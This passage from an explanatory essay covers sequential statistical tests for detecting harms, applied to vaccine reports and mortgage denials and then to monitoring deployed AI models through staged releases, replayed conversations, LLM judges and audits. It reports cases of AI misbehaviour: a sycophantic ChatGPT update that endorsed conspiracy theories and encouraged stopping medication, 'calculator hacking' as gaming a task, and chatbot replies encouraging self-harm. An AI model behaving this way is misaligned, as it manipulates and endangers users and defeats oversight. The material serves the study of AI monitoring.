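1 + λ(1 − βp) if it comes from the group, and 1 − λβp if it doesn't.

In the same example, with λ = 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4 and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If it sends 40%, the money typically grows by about 7% per report. Dai and colleagues adjust λ after every report, using only the reports so far. Their algorithm keeps the winnings close to those of the best fixed stake.

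Dai and colleagues use Bonferroni's correction to allow for many groups. In the betting test, this raises the winnings needed for a signal from $10 for one group to $290 for 29. At 7% growth per report, the gambler needs about 32 reports to reach $10 and 80 to reach $290. The wait more than doubles, but each added group lengthens it by less than the one before. Testing 290 groups would require another 32 reports. Dai and colleagues found that the correction caused only a fairly small delay in their vaccine data, where the largest excess was well above the factor they tested.

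### Replaying the myocarditis reports

To see how early the method could have worked, Dai and colleagues applied the tests to VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order the reports arrived. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, with a total type I error of 10%. National data gave vaccination by age and by sex separately, so they estimated the share of vaccinated people who were boys aged 12 to 17, for example, by multiplying the share aged 12 to 17 by the share who were male.

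The table gives the number of myocarditis reports from all groups at the time of each signal, with the date in 2021.

| Test | Men aged 18–29, factor 2 | Men aged 18–29, factor 3 | Boys aged 12–17, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Z-test | 34 (February 22) | 70 (March 30) | 256 (May 10) |
| Strict Z-test | 69 (March 28) | 111 (April 20) | 530 (May 30) |
| Betting test | 61 (March 23) | 80 (April 5) | 241 (May 8) |

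The betting test with a factor of 2 flagged men aged 18 to 29 by March 23, after 61 reports. All three tests flagged the boys later, which is unsurprising because regulators did not authorize a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May.

Dai and colleagues obtained those dates by testing for myocarditis, which they chose with hindsight. They suggest that case reports in early 2021 could have directed attention to it. Investigators without that clue would have had to test many other diagnoses too. For 100 diagnoses and 29 groups, the gambler would need $29,000 instead of $290. In the earlier example, that would take about 144 reports of the right diagnosis instead of 80.

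It's also unclear how much a signal in March would have established. Dai and colleagues chose the factor of 2 by assuming that people without myocarditis in any group would report it at no more than twice the average rate. If so, a signal means that at least some of the young men's reports were genuine. It doesn't mean that the vaccine caused those cases, because unvaccinated young men also get myocarditis more often than most people.

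The method also treats each group's share of the users, and of the reports, as constant. In early 2021 the vaccinated population was changing month by month as younger people became eligible. If the estimate of young men's share came from later in the campaign, it would have been too high for March and would have delayed the signal. Dai and colleagues also shuffled the reports into 100 random orders. After 100 reports, the approximate Z-test had flagged at least one group in every shuffled sequence, the betting test in about 80 and the strict Z-test in only about 20. In the real sequence the strict test needed just 69 reports, so young men were probably a larger share of the early reports than of the later ones. (Dai and colleagues say that the assumption of a constant share can be relaxed.)

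Publicity is a greater threat. If it makes doctors more likely to report myocarditis in young men, the report-to-incidence ratio for young men rises, and a value of b that was reasonable in March may be too low by June.

### A harder test: mortgage denials

Dai and colleagues also tried the method on US mortgage applications from 2019, in which journalists had found racial disparities. They used applications for conventional loans from three large lenders and counted an applicant as harmed if the lender refused the loan even though the applicant's debts were low relative to income. They defined 115 groups by race, sex and age.

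No real reports existed, so the study simulated three patterns of reporting among people whose applications had failed. In the most favorable pattern, 90% of those with healthy finances reported, but only 10% of those in the worst financial position did. In the second, everyone reported. In the least favorable, the first pattern's rates were reversed, so most reports came from people who didn't count as harmed.

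The table shows the results with β = 1.4, averaged over 100 random orderings. Each cell gives the number of reports before the first signal, followed by the true relative risk of the group that the test flagged.

| Who reports most | Approximate Z-test | Strict Z-test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 316 (1.69) | 4,306 (1.73) | 1,542 (1.77) |
| Everyone equally | 163 (1.62) | 3,214 (1.72) | 1,073 (1.72) |
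| People with poor finances | 95 (1.47) | 2,215 (1.66) | 718 (1.68) |

The betting test needed about a third as many reports as the strict Z-test and flagged groups with equal or slightly higher risk. The approximate Z-test was much faster but flagged groups that were less severely harmed. Misleading reports made every test signal sooner, so a quick signal doesn't necessarily mean the evidence is strong.

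The tests did better here than the theory guarantees. Dai and colleagues wanted to find groups with a relative risk of at least 1.2. In the three patterns, the highest report-to-incidence ratio of any group was 1.4, 2.3 and 2.7 times the average, so guaranteeing that threshold would require a β of about 1.7, 2.8 and 3.2. The highest β they tried was 1.8, and even then the tests were slow. With the most favorable reports, the betting test needed more than 16,000 on average to signal, and the strict Z-test never signaled within 40,000. Investigators may therefore wait a very long time if they insist on a guarantee. If they use a lower β, they have to trust that the worst reporting bias won't occur in the group they flag.

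Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low factor and raising it as reports accumulate, which their tests allow without further correction. A low factor identifies groups worth investigating, and a higher one gives a better idea of how large the disparity is.

Even a correct signal would not prove discrimination. The measure of harm is the share of a group's applicants who had healthy finances and were refused. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another had healthy finances, and lenders refused a tenth of those applicants in each group. The measured harm would be 6% in the first group and 3% in the second, even though lenders had treated similar applicants alike.

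### Public reports and unplanned looks

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), the single platform that is replacing its separate reporting databases. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases. AEMS began with reports on drugs, vaccines, other biological products, cosmetics and animal food, and the agency planned to add devices and its remaining products by the end of May. It publishes reports as they arrive, where it used to publish many of them quarterly. (For drugs, daily publication had already begun in August 2025, according to HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025).)

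The platform also makes the reports easier to analyze. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's advice to manufacturers, notes that users can sort reports and generate charts automatically, and predicts that advocacy groups and plaintiffs' lawyers will run their own analyses. Senior FDA sources told Fox News that the number of users rose by 3,000% during a pilot. The FDA warns on the dashboard page that the system contains duplicates and unverified reports.

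Faster publication could help outsiders notice a real harm sooner, but it also lets anyone test the data every day without a plan for controlling the type I error. Suppose someone monitors one event for one harmless product with an ordinary 5% test, and the reports are numerous and arrive steadily. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 13% if they test quarterly and over 40% if they test daily.

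The number of possible comparisons matters even more. If an analyst ran a single 5% test on each of the 28,425 pairs in GSK's old database, and every vaccine was harmless, about 1,400 pairs could look suspicious by chance. An anytime-valid test would let the analyst check one event every day, provided that event was chosen beforehand. Someone who searched 1,000 events for the most striking one would need betting winnings of $20,000 instead of $20 to keep the type I error at 5%. Readers who see only the striking result can't tell how many other events the analyst checked.

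Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, describe an exponential increase in disproportionality studies since databases became public, which has caused unjustified alarm and made true signals harder to find. They helped write READUS-PV, a guideline on what such studies should disclose. A response, *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, calls the guideline's value in reducing false positives speculative until someone tests it on real studies. A guideline for journal articles also has little influence over charts posted online.

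Public charts can affect later reports. A chart that appears to show a new side effect may attract news coverage, which leads more people to report that side effect and makes the next day's chart look worse.

The FDA also plans to make reporting easier. FDA sources told Fox News that 80% of reports never reach the agency because filing is so complicated. Easier filing would not affect disproportionality measures if reports increased by the same factor for all products and events. But a simpler form will probably add more mild complaints from patients than serious cases from hospitals, which already have staff to file them. Serious events would then make up a smaller share of reports, and the size of the drop would differ between products.

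## Monitoring deployed AI systems with sequential tests

AI developers usually have the count that voluntary reports lack. Every use of a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, which can log the whole exchange. (Models that people download and run on their own machines leave no such record.)

Testing before release misses rare failures in AI systems for the same reason that trials miss rare harms from vaccines. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 test runs of a model typically show no failure of the kind it studied. That result rules out only rates above about 1 in 670. A failure that occurs in 1 of 100,000 sessions would probably not appear in such a test, but it would occur 100 times a day in a service with 10 million daily sessions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about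 scale.

### Matching the parts

Each part of vaccine monitoring has a rough counterpart for an AI system.

| Vaccine monitoring | Deployed AI system | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: a dose | A session, or a task given to an AI agent | One person may have thousands of sessions |
| Adverse event: a new diagnosis code | An incident that an automated classifier finds in the log | Many consequences happen after the log ends |
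| Risk window: days or weeks after the dose | Usually the session itself | Some harms build up over weeks of use |
| Comparator: past rates, or other people on the same dates | An earlier version, or users still on it during a staged release | The developer can assign versions at random |
| Chart review | A person reads the transcript | The transcript may be complete, but it is private |
| Withdrawal or a new recommendation | A return to the earlier version | The company that runs the test also makes the decision |

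The definitions of exposure and incident need as much care as a vaccine study's case definition. For example, in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) ask how many of the conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm include an AI response that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. A developer can find such a response in its logs, but would rarely learn of a suicide. If the developer divided by all conversations, rather than only those in which people seek support, the rate would rise whenever more people in distress began using the product, even if the model's responses stayed the same.

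### How many sessions a test needs

Suppose a developer expects an incident in 1 of every 100,000 sessions and wants to detect a doubling with a type I error of 5% and a power of 90%. Wald's test with r = 2 has boundaries of 2.890 and −2.251. If the rate has doubled, the test ends at the upper boundary 90% of the time, so the average final score is about

0.9 × 2.890 − 0.1 × 2.251 = 2.376.

If the rate has doubled, the score rises by an average of 2 ln 2 − 1 = 0.3863 per expected incident. The test then takes about 2.376/0.3863 = 6.15 expected incidents, or 615,000 sessions, to signal, and about 12 incidents actually occur in that time. If the rate hasn't changed, the test takes about 650,000 sessions on average to stop. MaxSPRT with an upper limit of 20 expected incidents would signal a doubling after about 700,000 sessions on average, but could run to 2 million.

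This assumes that the developer records every incident. If it records 1% of them, the expected rate of recorded incidents is 1 in 10 million sessions, and the test needs about 61.5 million sessions. For a service with 10 million sessions a day, the wait grows from an hour and a half to six days, and about 1,230 incidents occur in that time instead of 12.

False flags also slow the test. Suppose the classifier catches every real incident but also flags 1 in 10,000 harmless sessions. When the real rate doubles, flags rise only from 11 to 12 per 100,000 sessions, and a test designed to detect that 9% increase needs about 5.4 million sessions. If people read the flagged transcripts and discard the false ones, 615,000 sessions are enough again, and the reviewers need to read only about 74 transcripts.

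Tests for rare incidents take longer on products with less traffic. *Wink* (2026) describes classifiers that check about 8,000 of a coding agent's runs each day, 10% of its traffic, for misbehavior. That sample was large enough for the problems it tracked, which affected about 29% of runs, but at the same rate a test for our 1-in-100,000 incident would take 77 days.

### Random assignment after release

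Software companies already release new versions in stages. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes canary testing, in which a company first gives the new version to a tiny random group of users and returns to the old one if the new one produces more errors. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that Netflix caught bugs and slowdowns by continuously monitoring such tests.

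A staged release gives an AI developer a randomized, concurrent comparison group, which vaccine programs don't have after approval. The developer also doesn't need to know the normal rate. The table applies Wald's binomial test to the same doubling, again with a 5% type I error and 90% power, for a service with 10 million sessions a day.

| Share of sessions on the new version | Average total sessions | Sessions on the new version | Time | Extra incidents |
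|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million | 7 hours | 14 |
| 10% | 7.0 million | 700,000 | 17 hours | 7 |
| 1% | 62 million | 620,000 | 6 days | 6 |

An even split is fastest but exposes the most people to the new version. With a 1% release, the old version has so many sessions that its rate is known almost exactly, and the new version needs only slightly more sessions than in the first calculation. A release to 10% seems the best of the three, since it halves the extra incidents and still gives an answer within a day.

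The alternative is to compare the new version with last month's rate, but evidence from OpenAI suggests that this would often mislead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. Rates often varied more while one version was in use than they changed when the next version replaced it. Changes to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may explain some of that variation, but they would distort a historical comparison just as much.

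### Replaying the same conversations

A developer can also give two versions of a system identical inputs. Vaccine safety has no equivalent, because nobody can observe the same person both vaccinated and unvaccinated over the same weeks. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A separate model then graded the replies for misbehavior. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic to check the predictions from the graded replies.

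For misbehaviors whose rates changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming a task, where the predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay environment and the live product, such as tools that behaved differently.

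So a replay is useful for finding problems before release, but it is a poor source for the expected count in a sequential test. If the predicted rate is half the true rate, incidents will appear to have doubled even if the model has not changed.

Very rare events are also hard to measure with replays, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out. The 1.3 million conversations amount to about 325,000 per release, in which a 1-in-100,000 incident would appear about three times. The ALE method is meant to address this by partly reversing a model's fine-tuning (its later, specialized training) until the failure is common, measuring its rate there and extrapolating back. The resulting estimate depends on the extrapolation as well as on the count.

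### Tests for a model already in use

Work on sequential tests for deployed models began with ordinary errors, such as a misread digit. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, wanted an alarm that ignores harmless changes in a model's inputs and responds only when its error rate rises. Their method has three steps:

1. Before release, estimate the error rate on labeled examples and calculate an upper confidence limit for it.
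2. After release, keep updating a lower confidence limit for the current error rate, using limits that stay valid however often one looks.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance chosen beforehand, such as 5 percentage points.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on a network trained to read clean handwritten digits, feeding it distorted ones in batches of 50 over 50 runs. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits consistently reduced the network's accuracy, although they consider it arguably the mildest to the human eye.

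The method suits errors that affect a few percent of cases, but it would need far more data for rare incidents. In one simulation, 1,000 labeled examples left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points in the original error rate, which is 2,500 times our incident rate of 1 in 100,000.

It also requires true answers for at least some cases after release, and these are hard to obtain. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces them with a score and raises an alarm when the share of production data scoring above a preset threshold rises significantly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a small number of true answers with predictions, which are easier to obtain.

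Another option is to monitor only the model's inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), FDA researchers Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues simulated a hospital that sent 100 CT images a day to a model trained on one viewing angle. After a month, the share of images from other angles rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%, and a CUSUM raised an alarm two days later. In another simulation, children's chest X-rays began to appear among adults'. The CUSUM detected this change quickly but had also raised false alarms before it. Such an alarm shows that the images have changed, but not why they changed or whether the model is making more mistakes.

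### When the grader changes

Most monitoring of language models uses another language model as the judge, and the judge can change too. A similar problem arose with whooping cough vaccines, when better recording of seizures made a vaccine look more dangerous. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of examples that people have already graded and having the current judge regrade some of them at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect those examples, so if the judge's scores on them shift, the judge has changed.

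Li runs one betting test on the product's scores and another on the fixed examples. If both raise an alarm at about the same time, the method attributes the change to the judge. When Li swapped in a different version of the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When Li made the judge's instructions stricter, the method attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 runs. Repeating a 5% test on a moving window of recent data, a common industry practice, raised alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

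Under this rule, if the product gets worse in the same week that the judge changes, the method attributes the alarm to the judge. A safety team would therefore have to fix the judge and test again before dismissing the alarm.

### Testing one run, and searching for weak spots

Some sequential tests monitor a single run of an AI system. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one that updates a betting score after each step, with the null hypothesis that the run will end correctly. The test can stop a bad run before it finishes, but a 5% false alarm rate per run would allow up to 50,000 false alarms in a million good runs. It also isn't designed for surveillance, which would show whether bad runs are becoming more common.

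An auditor, meanwhile, wants to find the kinds of request that a system handles badly, and picks each new test case in light of the previous results. Ordinary statistics doesn't permit this. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, make it legitimate by setting up two opposed null hypotheses:

- The model's null is that no sizable group of requests (at least 5% of the total in their experiments) has an average score below a chosen threshold.
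- The auditor's null is that the auditor's search will eventually find such a group.

Rejecting the model's null means the system has a weak spot, while rejecting the auditor's null means it has passed this particular audit. Both tests use betting, and the auditor may choose any case next and stop at any time, although the test of the auditor's null can begin only after a set number of cases.

Suppose the threshold is 83% accuracy and the auditor bets that some group's accuracy is 58%. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.42/0.17 = 2.47, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.58/0.83 = 0.70. If the group's accuracy is in fact 58%, the money grows from $1 to $20 in about 17 cases.

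Zhou and colleagues applied the method to a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The automated auditor was not given the categories, yet it learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In a separate experiment on science questions, an auditor that was told where the weakness was needed as few as 15 to 25 cases to detect it. Less adaptive auditors often passed systems that had a weak spot, so a pass means little unless the auditor is good at searching.

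These audits find weaknesses that are common within some group of requests. They can't replace a count of rare incidents, because auditors pick cases for their difficulty, and such cases can't be used to estimate the average rate. The audits would be most useful after a signal, to find which requests caused it.

### When many incidents share one cause

The session calculations treat incidents as independent. This is nearly true for most vaccine injuries, because one person's Bell's palsy doesn't cause another's. But all copies of an AI model are the same, so a prompt that makes one copy fail will tend to make the others fail when it spreads online. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model's outputs as a dependent process, in which earlier outputs influence later prompts.

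Suppose incidents arrive in clusters, each with a single cause, while the average rate stays at 1 in 100,000 sessions. The table shows the chance of a false alarm over 2 million sessions, in which 20 incidents are expected. The single test signals at 29 incidents. MaxSPRT uses its usual critical value of 3.628.

| Incidents per cluster | Single test at the end | MaxSPRT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 3.4% | 5% |
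| 2 | 8.3% | about 20% |
| 5 | 21% | about 40% |
| 10 | 32% | about 46% |

Clustering affects MaxSPRT more because MaxSPRT can signal on a few early cases. With clusters of five, a single cluster in the first 111,000 sessions is enough to trigger a signal, and the chance of that is 1 − e^(−1.11/5), or 20%. An anytime-valid test that assumed independent incidents would have the same weakness, since its bets would no longer be fair.

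Developers could count clusters instead of incidents, treating all failures with the same cause as one event. That restores the 5% error rate if reviewers can recognize a common cause. But if each cluster contains five incidents, detecting a doubling in the number of clusters takes about 3.1 million sessions instead of 615,000.

A staged release can solve the problem with less effort. If the developer randomly assigns each session to the old or new version, a prompt that spreads online will reach both versions in proportion to their number of sessions. When the version doesn't affect the outcome, each incident still has a known chance of coming from the new version, so the binomial test remains valid. This works only if the developer randomizes sessions. Canary tests usually randomize devices, so one determined user could produce a whole cluster of incidents on one version.

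### Updates and misuse

A vaccine stays much the same for years, while developers often replace AI models. Suppose a company updates its product every month and starts a new test each time. With a type I error of 5% per test, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% for a single kind of incident. For 20 kinds, the number Williams and colleagues tracked, the company could expect up to 12 false alarms a year.

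Large services can finish a test between updates, but a product with 8,000 sessions a day would have only 240,000 sessions in a month, or 2.4 expected incidents. MaxSPRT has 45% power to detect a doubling of the incident rate even when it can run to 5 expected incidents, so it would usually miss a doubling in that month. Combining several versions in one test would provide more data but dilute the effect of a fault that only one of them has.

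Misuse is even harder to fit into the vaccine model because some users deliberately try to cause the adverse event, which vaccine recipients do not. These users try hard to make an AI system produce dangerous material, and they share the methods that work. When somebody publishes a new method, incidents may rise tenfold with no change to the model. A randomized comparison of the old and new versions would show no difference, because the method works equally well on both. A CUSUM on the overall rate would detect the increase but could not distinguish a worse model from more frequent attacks. A developer needs both tests because whether the new version is worse and whether harm is increasing are separate questions.

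### Harms nobody listed beforehand

Rapid cycle analysis covers only events chosen beforehand, and a list of such events is more likely to omit something important for AI products than for vaccines. In 2022, for example, few people would have put emotional dependence on a chatbot near the top of the list.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, tested whether public posts could have given warning, using 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Their software grouped the posts into topics without a preset list, and a person chose which topics to follow. An anytime-valid test then checked whether each chosen topic had grown by more than 5%. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy began to rise after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The earliest alert for these posts came on October 29, 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged such effects.

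That result is impressive, with some reservations. The researchers chose the therapy topic in hindsight, and a test for gratitude toward ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time. With topics learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, no therapy test raised an alert. A post about therapy is also not an adverse event. Many of the writers were pleased, and the forum data don't include people who used ChatGPT this way without posting.

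A purpose-built system could collect better reports. Dai, Raji and colleagues, who knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI, propose one modeled partly on VAERS in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026, first version 2025). People affected by a particular AI system would report bad experiences, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would lead to action.

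The main example is an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. This informal reporting worked because the problem affected nearly everyone and made for entertaining posts. Complaints about a fault that harmed only a small group might never have spread.

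Who runs the test matters a great deal. A developer can match reports to its logs and fix the product, but it may also ignore the results. An outside body can press the developer to act on them, but would have little information beyond the reports. For example, the reporting test by Dai and colleagues from the previous section needs each group's share of the users, which the developer holds.

### Incident reporting in 2026

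Existing laws produce reports of serious incidents but no measure of use to serve as the denominator for an incident rate. Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities (Article 73), and providers of general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk must report them to the EU's AI Office (Article 55). According to Mengesha and colleagues, no rule requires the authorities to combine or publish these reports. California's SB 53 covers only a few frontier developers and the most serious events, such as catastrophic harm and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act will have similar coverage from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting rules as of May 2026.

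The EU also expects some providers to monitor their products after release, under Article 72 of the AI Act and a code of practice for general-purpose models. Neither specifies how to analyze the data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the relevant information into data on where companies have integrated a model, how people use the applications, and incidents. Incident reports provide only the last of these, and calculating an incident rate also requires at least one of the other two.

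Public databases have the same gap. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect mostly news stories, which overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for their question about chatbots and self-harm. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimate of the number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries each described many cases, including one based on OpenAI's own statement about its users, and these three must account for nearly all of the total. A sequential test on such estimates would signal at once, mostly because a company decided to publish a number.

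Developers' own disclosures come closest to providing a rate of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues report misbehavior per 100,000 ChatGPT replies, but they left out business customers, the coding product, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. OpenAI's own models did the grading, and outsiders can't check the counts.

### Would a vaccine-style regime work?

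There is little monitoring of deployed AI systems. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting a critical first step toward judging what regulation achieves. A sequential plan would go further, because it commits a developer in advance to particular events, a comparator, a threshold and a response. Without that commitment, a company under commercial pressure can find a reason to wait for another week of data.

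AI developers could address privacy concerns by sharing only counts of sessions and confirmed incidents, just as the Vaccine Safety Datalink's health plans share only counts. An outside body could keep its own set of human-graded examples, as in Li's method, and use them to check that a developer's classifier had not become more lenient. Developers may still resist sharing session counts, because they reveal how well a product is selling.

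Other objections are harder to answer. A test that signals after a dozen incidents is useless for a catastrophe that must never happen, and a near miss of that kind should be investigated immediately. Small developers may never have enough sessions for the test to work, and nobody has the logs for downloaded models. Companies might also concentrate on the listed events and neglect others, because only the listed events count against them.

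These objections limit where the regime would apply, but the remaining area is large. The regime seems worth having for big hosted services, when the incidents are rare, recognizable in a transcript, and serious but not catastrophic. False alarms should also do less harm there than they do for vaccines. A false alarm about a vaccine can leave people unprotected against a disease, while a false alarm about a new model usually keeps users on the old one for a few more days. Developers could therefore accept a type I error rate well above 5% in exchange for earlier warnings, at least while the old version is still running.
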